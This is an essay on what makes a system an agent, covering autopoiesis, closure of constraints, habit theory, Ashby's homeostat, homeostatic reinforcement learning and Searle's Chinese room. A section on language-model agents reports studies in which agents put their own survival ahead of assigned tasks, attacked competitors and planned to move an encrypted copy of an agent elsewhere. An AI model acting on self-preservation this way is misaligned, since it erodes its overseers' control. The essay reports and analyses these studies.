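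Whether designers still direct a system depends more on its present situation than on its past. Suppose both defenders can still learn and forget, they now face attackers with honest arrows, and blocking a door automatically triggers the reward. Both will unlearn the bad habit, the trained defender no faster than the programmed one. If the trainer instead freezes their strengths or keeps rewarding them for moving left, neither will improve. This test is close to Russell and Norvig's measure of autonomy. It is limited because someone still had to decide that blocking a door would trigger a reward.

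### Agency as modelling

Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment and uses the model in later interactions. On this account, a system can be an agent without having learned its mechanism. They see common ground with Briegel in the idea that agency is action based on internal modelling, but they require much less of a model, since sorting incoming information into categories is enough. More complex agents also use records of their own past activity, and still more complex ones simulate situations they have never met, as projective simulation does.

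Under this definition, even the hard-wired defender is probably an agent, because it distinguishes two kinds of arrow and moves accordingly. Designers could then build a system that was an agent from the start, without handing over control through learning. This avoids the puzzles about engineered histories, but it makes agency very common. Barzegar and colleagues accept that a single electron might qualify in principle, if it could categorise its surroundings using its position and spin. They admit this is counterintuitive and suggest distinguishing levels of agency or raising the threshold for it.

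They also allow agency to depend on how a theory divides up the world. An atom can be an agent if we regard it as a collection of particles, but not as a single unit. This is hard to reconcile with the naturalistic constraint, which requires a capacity to belong to the system itself, not just to a description of it.

The definition also gives little basis for judging whether a model is good or bad. Barzegar and colleagues deliberately use a thin notion of a norm, which requires only that the model inform later interactions. The defender trained to run the wrong way meets this requirement because its memory guides nearly every move, yet it lets nearly every attacker through. We call that a failure because we know what a defender is for, but the defender itself loses nothing when an attacker gets past.

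## Must an agent maintain its own existence?

A bacterium starves if it keeps failing, unlike the defender in the invasion game. According to a long tradition in philosophy and biology, norms come from this difference. On this view, things can go well or badly only for a system that has to keep itself going, so only such a system has goals of its own. A bacterium can then be an agent without ever learning anything, but learning a great deal isn't enough to make a program an agent.

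### From Kant to autopoiesis

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant called organisms natural purposes, meaning things that are both cause and effect of themselves. A tree grows its leaves, and the leaves feed the tree. The cogs in a watch move one another but don't make one another, and a broken watch doesn't repair itself. Kant thought people cannot understand organisms without treating them as if they had purposes, but he took this to be a fact about human judgement and did not conclude that organisms really have purposes. As *Unveiling Emergence and Holism in Biology* notes, he considered both purpose and mechanism essential for understanding living things.

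In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the same circularity in chemical terms. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if its network of processes makes the components that keep the network running and separate it from its surroundings. A cell's reactions build its membrane, for example, and without the membrane the reacting chemicals would drift apart. Maturana and Varela denied that such systems have purposes, because they thought purposes existed only in observers' descriptions. Varela later changed his mind, and in a 2002 paper he and Andreas Weber argued that autopoiesis makes Kant's natural purposes real.

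Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, pointed out a gap in this argument in 2005. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, because a cell either keeps producing itself or doesn't. Suppose a cell dies if its energy store falls below 10 units. With 40 units it is alive whether the store is rising or falling, but if the store is falling by 3 units a minute, the cell has ten minutes left. Autopoiesis alone gives us no reason to call a rising store better than a falling one, since the cell is producing itself in both cases.

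Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, a system's capacity to distinguish trends that lead towards the limit of survival from those that lead away, and to counteract the dangerous ones before it reaches the limit. An adaptive cell might respond at 30 units by swimming elsewhere or growing more slowly. Di Paolo described an action as an event with distinct phases, in which the system senses a bad trend, starts to respond, reverses the trend and then stops responding.

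### Closure of constraints

In 2015, Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio defined what it means for a system's parts to produce each other. Their account starts from constraints, which direct a process without being used up by it. A pipe directs water, and an enzyme speeds up a reaction but is unchanged by it. Over longer periods, pipes rust and enzymes fall apart, so something has to replace them. A set of constraints has closure if each one depends on at least one other for its existence and helps produce or maintain at least one other.

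Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, follows such a loop through a single cell:

1. The cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and other large molecules from nutrients.
2. The proteins fold into working shapes, and molecules assemble into larger structures such as membranes. They can do this only in the right chemical conditions.
3. Transport proteins in the membrane maintain those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves the cell. They also let in the nutrients for the first step.

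The transport proteins come from the first two steps, which closes the loop. The cell still needs matter and energy from outside and would run down without them.

A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts and vaporises wax, the vapour burns and produces more heat, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. Jaeger groups flames with hurricanes and eddies, which maintain a pattern by using up energy. Organisms also use some of the energy to build the constraints that channel it. The flame's main constraint is the wick, which someone made and the flame gradually destroys.

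### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, turned these ideas into a definition. They require an agent to meet three conditions. It must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the boundary (individuality). It must be an active source of its interactions with those surroundings (interactional asymmetry). And it must regulate these interactions according to a norm that comes from its own organisation (normativity). They judge several cases as follows:

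| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the water benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

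The second condition is the hardest to make precise. We can't just ask which side supplies the energy, because a gliding bird acts although the wind does most of the work. Statistics don't settle it either, since someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues instead ask which side changes the conditions of the interaction. If S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment, then

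change in S per unit of time = F(S, E), under conditions Q

change in E per unit of time = G(S, E), under conditions Q

change in p = H(S), for a limited time

Here p stands for some of the conditions Q. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the system and its environment affect each other. The third is not, because only the system changes p. By pushing off, the diver replaces the conditions of standing on rock with those of free fall. Gravity then causes nearly all of the motion, but it does so because the diver changed the conditions.

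Their full definition describes an agent as a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation. The network must also depend on its environment to survive, and must change how it interacts with that environment in ways that help maintain some of these processes.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It compares the sugar concentration now with that of a few seconds ago and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising, so it drifts towards the sugar. Barandiaran and colleagues stress that the bacterium has no map of its surroundings and detects only a series of stronger and weaker signals. It still meets their conditions for agency, because it changes its own movements and so obtains the sugar that keeps its metabolism running.

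The flame arguably meets the first part of the definition, since its melting, burning and rising air would each stop without the others. It fails the second part because it doesn't burn more slowly to save fuel or move to another candle when the wax runs low. The philosopher Mark Bickhard used the same pair of examples to distinguish systems that only maintain themselves from systems that can switch between ways of doing so.

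Even the flame is not an entirely clear case. In a modern candle, the braided wick curls as it burns, so its tip reaches the edge of the flame and burns away. This keeps the flame from growing too large and wasting wax. We could describe this as the flame changing the conditions of its own burning, or as one more step in a chemical process. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that modellers can often choose between such descriptions, and would like a more principled test.

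The bacterium raises a different difficulty. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* will swim towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. Its receptors respond to the chemicals themselves, so its need for energy doesn't directly control its swimming. Barandiaran and colleagues use the example of a bacterium whose swimming does depend on its metabolism, and some bacteria do navigate this way. They leave open whether mechanisms that serve the organism but operate independently of the rest of it, such as reflexes, count as producing action. If they don't, much of what *E. coli* does is not action. If they do, it is hard to explain why they serve the organism without mentioning that evolution selected them for doing so.

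### Jaeger's case against artificial agents

Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher at the University of Vienna, concludes from closure that algorithms cannot be agents, even when they control robots. His argument has three steps:

1. An agent sets its own goals. Organisms can do this because they manufacture themselves, which gives them the basic goal of staying alive. Algorithms get their goals from people.
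2. In an organism, symbols and body are inseparable. Engineers keep a computer's software as separate as possible from its hardware, so an algorithm can affect the world only through equipment that someone else provides.
3. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and misleading and they have to find out what is relevant. Algorithms live in a small world, where their code and data define every problem in advance.

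The first step can't rest only on where goals come from, since Jaeger accepts that natural selection often produces an organism's goal-directed behaviour. A better reason is that an organism's success keeps the organism in existence. Jaeger points out that people can store, erase and reload an algorithm without affecting its performance, while a cell has to work constantly to persist. Laboratories can store bacteria too, in freezers, but a thawed bacterium has to resume that work at once or die. This is a real difference between cells and ordinary programs. The argument was supposed to show that it also separates agents from everything else, but Jaeger largely assumes this by treating staying alive as the goal on which the others depend.

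For the second step, Jaeger describes how a cell reads its genes. Three-letter stretches of DNA stand for particular amino acids, much as symbols in a program stand for operations. But the enzymes that read the DNA are themselves made this way, as if a program had to build the processor that runs it. They also work only after folding into shapes that no gene specifies.

Biologists can nevertheless separate the two to some extent. In 2010 Craig Venter's team assembled a bacterial genome from a sequence stored on a computer and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell's descendants had only the new genome and made the proteins it specified. The team still needed a living cell to read the genome, as Jaeger would expect, but the "software" had come from elsewhere. Externally supplied equipment doesn't prevent action either. Someone with a cochlear implant hears through a device that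 engineers designed, and still acts when answering a question. Jaeger could reply that the rest of this person is self-made, which may be true but brings us back to the first step.

The third step concerns the problem of relevance. To search for a solution, a system must first decide which possibilities to consider. If it decides this by searching too, it must first decide which possibilities to consider in that search, and so on without end. Jaeger concludes that no algorithm can solve the problem in general, yet even a bacterium can deal with it, because it has evolved ways to tell nutrients from toxins.

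But because of those mechanisms, the bacterium doesn't have to discover what is relevant. *E. coli* has only about five kinds of receptor for steering, and evolution fixed in advance what they detect. Every learner needs an inductive bias for the same reason. If an evolved filter ends the regress for the bacterium, it is unclear why a trained filter couldn't do the same for a machine. Jaeger answers that nothing matters to an algorithm because it isn't alive, which again relies on the first step. He also wrote that algorithms cannot handle ambiguity or common sense. Language models now routinely do both, though he would call this mimicry.

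The argument therefore depends almost entirely on self-manufacture. Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate self-production, but he does not accept that such a simulation would be alive. He leaves room for another kind of artificial agent, and predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory.

### Agents that give up their lives

Mating does not seem to be a malfunction even when it kills the animal, which counts against the view that all norms come from staying alive. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia, liver damage and internal bleeding, and die soon afterwards. Males that researchers keep away from females live longer. If self-maintenance were the only standard, the isolated males would be doing better, and an organism that sacrificed itself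 would be making the worst possible mistake.

Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefits to offspring and relatives, and treats human suicide as an exception that takes great effort. He also holds that organisms must pass their organisation on to their offspring if they are to evolve. One could then say that the lineage must persist, not the individual. This accounts for *Antechinus*, but it gives up what made self-maintenance appealing, which was that success and failure make a difference to the system itself. A male that dies after mating gains nothing from the survival of his lineage.

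People also risk their lives for strangers and go on hunger strike for political causes. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition can partly accommodate such cases, because it requires an action to maintain only some of the processes that make up the agent. A hunger striker may be preserving a way of life while harming their body. Existence would then be one value among several, and the other values would need a separate source.

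### Would selective history do better?

Failed actions are also a problem for the definition. A fox that chases a hare and loses it has only wasted energy. Read literally, the definition implies that the chase wasn't an action, because it didn't help to maintain the fox. A more sensible definition would require that chasing *tends* to maintain foxes, but it would have to specify in which circumstances. On the selected-effects theory, these are the circumstances in which chasing helped the fox's ancestors.

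Supporters of self-maintenance can explain what makes something a failure without mentioning ancestors. Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, say that a heart ought to pump at a certain rate because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body now depend on it. In the same way, a fox's body depends on enough of its chases succeeding, so a chase that catches nothing is a failure regardless of what happened to earlier foxes.

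This reply works less well for behaviour that never benefits the individual. DiFrisco and Gawne mention insects that lay their eggs on car bonnets and panes of glass, apparently mistaking these surfaces for water. This is an error, but laying the eggs in water would not have kept the insect alive either. Selection easily explains the error, since the insect's ancestors left offspring by responding to reflections from water.

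The case of Swampman, the accidental duplicate, supports the self-maintenance account. He has no evolutionary past, but his heart has to pump from the first minute or he will die. Selective history explains why organisms have their mechanisms, including those that serve only reproduction, while self-maintenance explains why it matters to an individual now whether many of those mechanisms work. Neither seems to account for all the norms that biologists recognise.

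### Is biological agency a research programme?

The sharpest criticism comes from biology. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne divide goal-directedness into adaptation, which natural selection explains, and the pursuit of goals that an animal represents in its mind, which requires a complex nervous system. They think this leaves nothing for a general notion of agency to explain.

They use wound healing as an example. Saying that a wound heals because the organism pursues the goal of healing doesn't explain how the wound heals or predict when healing will fail. Biologists have learned about both by studying the signals that control clotting, inflammation and cell growth. Experimenters also cannot test whether an organism "as a whole" causes its parts to behave in a certain way, because they cannot disturb the whole without disturbing some part of it.

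DiFrisco and Gawne also object to describing simple switches as choices. *E. coli* prefers glucose, but starts digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. Physicists would call this a system with two stable states. Layers of heated fluid also switch between stable patterns of flow, and nobody thinks they are choosing. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that extending it to all life risks implying that all life has a kind of self-awareness.

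These arguments mainly concern biologists who say that mechanisms and selection cannot explain agency. DiFrisco and Gawne treat the theory of self-maintaining cells separately. They accept that a cell's parts depend on one another, but think biologists can explain this without the word "agency". The criticism has more force against Barandiaran (2025), who argues in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that self-maintaining systems give rise to a distinctive form of causation.

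In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball says he thinks the critics have mistaken agency, a phenomenon, for a rival theory. He compares agency to photosynthesis, which is real even though it consists entirely of molecular processes. Adaptation explains why foxes in general chase hares, but whether a particular fox will chase a particular hare also depends on how hungry the fox is, whether it has young to look after, and how likely it is to succeed. Ball suggests that a theory of agency could explain how organisms combine such considerations and settle conflicts between goals.

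That would be a research programme if it led to experiments that biologists would not otherwise think of. The 2009 definition does suggest offering a bacterium a chemical it can detect but not use, to see whether its need for energy affects its response. But Adler did almost exactly this without any theory of agency. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a middle position. They find that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, but risk leaving things out.

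Fulda, who defends biological agency, similarly objects that the theory of closure identifies the physical organisation that makes agency possible, but doesn't show that we need goals to explain what this organisation does. He proposes identifying agents first by their persistent and flexible behaviour, and then using closure to explain what produces it. This is reasonable, although DiFrisco and Gawne would reject the first step. They argue that the same behaviour is usually compatible with many goals. For instance, multicellular organisms tend to die under a wide range of conditions, but we don't conclude that death is their goal.

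### Habits that sustain themselves

Barandiaran and Rama keep the idea of self-maintenance but apply it to behaviour instead of metabolism. A habit can keep itself going. Each time someone takes the same path to work, the relevant connections in the brain get stronger, which makes the path easier to take again. If they stop taking it, the habit fades.

On the habit-based view of agency, a single habit doesn't make an agent, since it resembles a parasite more than a person. An agent needs a web of habits and simpler sensorimotor schemes that support and compete with one another. Sensorimotor schemes are practised ways of coordinating movement with perception, such as reaching for something one sees. Cooking, for example, relies on chopping and shopping, and gives a person reasons to keep doing both. A norm arises because what happens to one habit can strengthen or weaken the rest of the web.

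Goals, on this account, are tensions that organise behaviour until something resolves them. Barandiaran and Rama reject the simpler view that a goal is whatever state a system settles into, since no system could then fail, and every organism's ultimate goal would be death. They require goal-directed behaviour to meet conditions at each stage:

- The goal must shape the behaviour from the start. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note was not walking down the street in order to find it.
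- While acting, the system must be able to correct for disturbances and find another way around obstacles.
- When it succeeds, it must move on to something else that fits its wider goals.
- When it fails, it must adjust its method, try a different one or give up in a way that affects what it does next. Repeating the same movement regardless, like a faulty washing machine stuck in its cycle, doesn't count.

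Barandiaran and Rama's main example is an error that the psychologist Jean Piaget studied in babies aged about 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and each time the baby finds it. The adult then hides it in place B while the baby watches. After a few seconds, the baby reaches for A again. More practice with A makes the error more likely, while having the baby stand instead of sit for the B trials makes it less likely. In their view, the baby is repeating a well-practised reach that no longer serves its goal of getting the toy.

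This case suits the theory because the baby's mistake doesn't threaten its life, and we can describe the mistake without mentioning evolution. It also shows that we can't judge an action only by whether it helps a habit persist. Reaching for A strengthens the habit of reaching for A, but it is still wrong given what the baby wants.

### What this would allow a robot

The 2009 definition left open the possibility of agents without metabolism. The theory of habits suggests that a robot might become one if its pattern of behaviour maintained itself, even if its body were built in a factory.

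Suppose a household robot's habits each gain one unit of strength with every use and lose 2% of their strength every day. A habit used once a day levels off at about 50 units, and one that the robot stops using loses half its strength in about five weeks. Fetching the post takes the robot past some plants, which prompts it to water them. Watering empties the can, so the robot goes to the kitchen to refill it, and the way back leads past the front door, where it looks for post. Each habit therefore leads to the next. If someone moves the plants, the watering habit starts to fade, and the others will fade too unless the robot finds the plants or develops a new routine that reconnects the habits.

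A robot that responded like this would have a standard that no one set for it task by task, and it would meet at least a rough version of all three conditions. A robot that stopped when it could not find the plants would not meet them. Barandiaran and Rama point out that a robot that halts after finishing a task may just have reached the end of its instructions, and its success may be only an observer's interpretation. The door-opening robot that learned by Q-learning would also fail to meet the conditions, although Butlin counts it as an agent. It learns to maximise a reward that someone else fixed, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that systems which only optimise an externally fixed function are not models of agency.

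One worry about this account is that a web of habits can sustain itself without being good for the one who has it. A gambler's friendships, daily routine and ways of coping with stress may all support the gambling. If success means keeping the web intact, giving up gambling would be a failure, but most gamblers who manage it would call it a success. Barandiaran and Rama can reply that the gambler belongs to a wider web, which includes a family and a job that the gambling threatens. The household robot has no wider web, so whatever preserves its routine counts as success.

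The robot's habits must also be able to fade. If its designer turned off the fading, or restored the habits' old strengths from a backup every night, moving the plants would no longer put any habit at risk.

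## Have machines been built that have something at stake?

Engineers have been building machines that adapt to protect their own condition since the 1940s, and some adapt well. It is harder to show that the condition matters to the machine and is not just another number its designer chose.

### Ashby's homeostat

In *Design for a Brain*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) sought to explain how an animal can come to behave suitably without already having the knowledge to do so. A kitten, for example, behaves chaotically near a fire at first and appropriately later. His explanation starts from essential variables, quantities such as body temperature that an animal must keep within limits to survive. When one of them moves too far from its normal value, something in the nervous system changes at random, and continues to change until the variable is back within its limits. The animal then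 keeps the resulting arrangement.

Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to test this reasoning. It has four units, each with a magnet that can swing to either side of a central position, and works as follows:

1. Each unit sends the others an electric current that depends on how far its magnet is from the centre.
2. The incoming currents push the unit's own magnet. The unit's settings determine how hard each current pushes and in which direction.
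3. With suitable settings, the magnets settle at the centre and return there if someone moves them. With unsuitable ones, they swing further and further out.
4. When a magnet is about 45 degrees from the centre, a switch on its unit moves to a new group of settings. It keeps moving at regular intervals until the magnet comes back.

Each of the four switches has 25 positions, which gives 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the settings from a published table of random numbers, so he had not selected ones that would work.

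A single unit connected to itself shows why some settings fail. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, which describes a robot based on Ashby's design, gives the equation of motion. With its constants set to 1, it becomes:

acceleration of the magnet = a × distance from the centre − velocity

The last term is drag. The current pushes the magnet back towards the centre if the setting a is negative, and away from it if a is positive. In one test, Ashby reversed the connection, which changed the sign of a. The magnet swung out past its limit, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, the switch went through three bad settings before the fourth worked. If half the settings work, a search takes four or more steps one time in eight.

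The second reversal restored the original connection, so the setting from the start of the test would have worked again, but the machine had no record of it. Ashby's machine therefore adapts to what happens to it but does not get better at adapting, so it failed the stricter test that Buckley and colleagues applied to their spring networks.

Ashby also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The machine became unstable, then changed its settings until it was stable again. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable once more, so the new settings were stable only with the fibre in place. This is good evidence that Ashby had not built the solution in. He compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected to an aircraft's controls the wrong way round. The automatic pilot would roll the plane over, while a homeostat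 would change its own connections until it levelled the plane, if it had time to do so before the plane crashed.

According to Ashby, a designer would have to adjust at least a thousand numbers to stabilise an ordinary system with a thousand variables, but would need to specify only about six things for a system like the homeostat. However, such a system needs time to find suitable settings. If each unit has an even chance of a suitable setting on each attempt, and all the units must have one at once, four units need 16 attempts on average and forty need about a trillion.

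Ashby specified the homeostat's 45-degree limit. He noted that an animal must respond before its essential variables reach the point at which it dies, a requirement that also appears in Di Paolo's later account of adaptivity. The homeostat has a limit at which it responds but none at which it breaks down. Ashby repeatedly made its magnets swing out of range without damaging the machine.

### A robot with inverted vision

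People who wear spectacles that distort their vision can gradually adapt to them. Di Paolo (2000), in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, reproduced this in a simulated robot by applying Ashby's idea to a neural network. A neuron's connections change only when its activity is outside a set range.

Di Paolo used artificial evolution to produce robots that approached a series of lights while keeping their neurons within range. He then swapped the signals from the left and right light sensors. The robots could no longer approach the lights, and in most cases their neurons went out of range, which set off changes in the connections between neurons. After a long period of failure, the robots approached the lights again. They also recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors. Di Paolo called these results promising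 but preliminary.

Santos, Husbands and Froese (2010), in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, point out that Di Paolo's robots had evolved only under normal vision, so evolution had not prepared them specifically for inverted vision. In their follow-up, a robot with three neurons had its sensors swapped every 250 seconds. After the first swap it mostly turned on the spot. It improved over about 10,000 seconds of simulated time, after which it could approach lights with the sensors either way round. It no longer had to change its connections after each swap, so it had kept the old solution while acquiring the new one, which the homeostat could not do.

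Santos and colleagues averaged these results over 10,000 runs of their best robot, but they had selected their robots for adapting to inverted vision. They even gave higher scores to robots that failed at first and recovered later. Di Paolo's experiment is therefore better evidence that such a robot can cope with something unforeseen, though theirs shows more clearly how the adaptation works.

Di Paolo's robots find their way to a light as they bring their neurons back into a permitted range. The two go together because Di Paolo selected robots that did both. A robot could presumably also bring its neurons back into range by turning away from the light and staying there. The selection procedure therefore created the link between the robot's internal condition and its success, along with much of the robot's wiring. Di Paolo also chose to define a permitted range, and a neuron that leaves it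 suffers no damage.

Di Paolo did not claim to have built a system with goals of its own. In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) write that a designer's goals remain external to a robot, however adaptive the robot is. They regard simulations like these as models that help to explain autonomy without being autonomous themselves.

### Rewards that depend on need

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer decides how much reward each outcome brings. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead calculate reward from the state of the body. Each internal variable h, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a setpoint, its ideal value. The further the variable is from its setpoint, the greater the drive to correct it:

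drive = (|setpoint − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = drive before the outcome − drive after it

The numbers n and m determine how steeply the drive rises. With several variables, the drive is the root of the sum of their terms. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of its distance from the setpoint. An animal that is 3 units short of energy has a drive of 9. A meal worth 2 units leaves it 1 unit short, with a drive of 1, so the meal brings a reward of 8. The same meal brings a reward of 4 to an animal that is 2 units short, and a reward of −4 to an animal already at the setpoint, because it takes that animal 2 units past it. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the same formulas to the appetite for salt.

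Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximises its rewards in this sense also keeps its body as close as possible to the setpoint over time, provided that it gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose that the drive equals the deficit and that an animal is 10 units short. If it eats at once, its reward is 10. If it first lets the deficit grow to 90 and then removes it, its rewards are −80 and 90, which also add up to 10, even though the larger deficit could kill it. If the later reward counts for only 0.9 of its value, the total for waiting falls to −80 + 0.9 × 90 = 1, so eating at once is better.

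The theory also explains how animals can correct a problem before it occurs. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up at the signal, and had not simply become less sensitive to ethanol. A simulated agent rewarded according to the formula learned to do the same.

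In 2024 Naoto Yoshida and colleagues scaled the method up with deep neural networks, and their simulated agents behaved differently depending on their internal state. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the method to feeding over longer periods. Such an agent can learn when food is worth having, so its programmer does not have to assign a value to every meal.

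The programmer still supplies the setpoint, the formula for the drive and the effect of each food on the internal variables. For a rat, such numbers describe its body, and a rat that gets too little food will die whatever its brain calculates. A simulated agent has no body beyond these numbers, so starving does it no harm unless the programmer has also written a rule that starvation ends the simulation.

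### Language models that pay their way

Some researchers have tried to give language models a reason to keep themselves running. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents based on language models into a simulated grid world. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and an agent died when it ran out. Nobody told the agents to survive. When energy was scarce, they sometimes put survival ahead of an assigned task, and even attacked competitors. But they cannot have learned this behavior from dying. They may have been doing what characters in their position usually do, since language models train on a vast amount of writing by and about creatures that want to live.

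The follow-up, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), ran six agents on the real internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. Each combined a language model (a version of Claude, Gemini, GPT or Gemma) with programs that stored memories, checked messages and suggested things to do. The models' weights did not change. The agents kept what they learned in files, including a description of themselves that they could rewrite, and read these files whenever they woke up. Each agent started with 600 dollars, and every use of its model cost money. The researchers counted running out as death. The agents could publish their work and receive payments. Nobody assigned them tasks, but people created accounts for them and repaired faults.

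None of the agents earned enough to keep itself running. From 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of 15 dollars a day. In June an agent called sami earned the first money that any of them had made unprompted, when a stranger paid 5 dollars for a book of essays it had compiled and published. Masumori and colleagues conclude that a language model that is good at solving the problems people give it is much worse at finding problems whose solutions would keep it running.

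The agents did respond to difficulties. After one of them ran a command using an access key from an unsolicited email, they began to record how much they trusted each contact. But the researchers solved some of the most pressing problems themselves. In the early weeks sami woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval. Much of what the agents did had little to do with survival; one, for example, composed more than a thousand pieces of music.

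The share of messages that agents sent without anyone having written to them in the previous 15 minutes rose steeply after Masumori and colleagues changed the agents' instructions. They had originally instructed the agents not to pursue goals of their own, including self-preservation. In late April they removed this instruction and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of this change from anything that emerged by itself, so the rise is not clear evidence of growing autonomy. The agents also came across information about the project and sometimes discussed it.

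The project had no control group, and Masumori and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. A group of agents with the same instructions but no budget would help to show whether the budget affected what the agents did. Even a clear difference would not show that they had something to lose, because they were responding to the balance recorded in their files. An agent would economise just as much if that balance were false and someone else were secretly paying its bills.

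### Whose limits are they?

People chose the 45 degrees, the permitted range of a neuron, the setpoint and the 600 dollars. On this evidence, a battery level that a programmer specifies in code is also an imported goal. Defenders of such machines reply that organisms did not choose their limits either, since evolution set them.

The reply is right that a goal can belong to a system that did not choose it, but it leaves out Ashby's distinction between the point at which an animal responds and the point at which it dies. Evolution set the temperature at which a rat shivers, much as a programmer sets when a robot should look for its charger. But the rat dies of cold because the chemical reactions it depends on slow down and fail, and evolution can change this limit only by changing what the rat is made of. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, a programmer could save a dying agent by changing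 the energy level at which it dies from 0 to −1,000, whereas changing the level at which a starving rat feels hungry would not save it.

OpenLife's budget is somewhere in between. The money was real, and the companies that supply the models would not have provided them for free. But when the agents could not support themselves, the researchers changed the rules and kept them running. Stopping an agent would not have destroyed it either, since its files and the model's weights would have remained. The agents drew up a plan for moving an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere if its computer failed.

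A robot with a physical battery is a better case, because it will stop when the battery is empty, whatever its program. But it will work again as soon as someone charges it. Di Paolo and Iizuka also require a system to be precarious, meaning that its parts would run down without the organisation of the whole, even if nothing else about their surroundings changed. A cell meets this requirement, but a robot doesn't, because its motors last longer in storage than in use.

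A machine has a real stake if it will physically break down unless its own activity prevents it. NASA's Spirit rover partly met this condition on Mars. It needed sunlight to power the heaters that protected its electronics, so it spent its winters parked on slopes that tilted its solar panels towards the sun. In 2009 it got stuck in soft ground and could not reach such a slope, and it stopped communicating the following March, probably because of the cold. Spirit met the condition only partly because, although driving could protect it, people on Earth decided where it drove.

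Many household boilers have something at stake. They switch themselves on when the water inside them is close to freezing, because ice would burst their pipes. It would be odd to call a boiler an agent for this, so having something at stake cannot be enough for agency. The boiler also learns nothing, since its designers built in the right response. The homeostat and Di Paolo's robot, by contrast, find their own responses but lose nothing if they fail.

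An engineer could in principle build a boiler that had to learn from experience how to keep itself from freezing. The engineer would supply its parts and its capacity to learn, but could not save it by changing the temperature at which water freezes. Di Paolo and Iizuka would still require more, because the boiler could not rebuild itself. They see no contradiction in designing a machine that could. The designer would provide suitable materials and conditions, then let the system form and maintain itself.

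## Is simulated learning still learning?

Many of the learners described so far have no bodies. Di Paolo's robots and the network of creeping springs were simulated on a computer, as were the lights they approached and the forces that pulled on them. It is unclear whether such systems really learn and act or only simulate doing so. Simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet, but simulating a calculator, as a phone does, produces real sums, and learning and agency might resemble either case.

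### Fires, rainstorms and adding machines

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, and asked why anyone would expect simulated understanding to be understanding. He argued that a computer can simulate something just by turning the right inputs into the right outputs, but that a system can duplicate it only if it has the causal powers that produce the real thing. Searle thought mental states probably depend on the chemistry of brains, much as milk depends on the chemistry of lactation.

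Searle's main argument is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English, which tells him which Chinese symbols to pass out in reply to the symbols he receives. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because the man does everything a computer does when it runs one. Some critics reply that the whole system understands Chinese, even if the man doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head without understanding any Chinese.

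Learning, as defined earlier, doesn't require understanding. Suppose the man instead receives pairs of numbers, with instructions for training the single-weight network that learned to multiply by three. He keeps the weight on a sheet of paper and corrects it after each example. He may have no idea what the numbers are for, but his answers get better because of the examples. The man and his paper have together learned to triple numbers, even though he doesn't know it.

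Searle could object that these are answers only to the people who read them. He says his adding machine can calculate but its symbols mean nothing to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a view on which even a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. But learning doesn't require a reader. If an engineer connects a trained network to a gate on a conveyor belt, ripe tomatoes fall into one box and unripe ones into another, whether or not anyone is watching.

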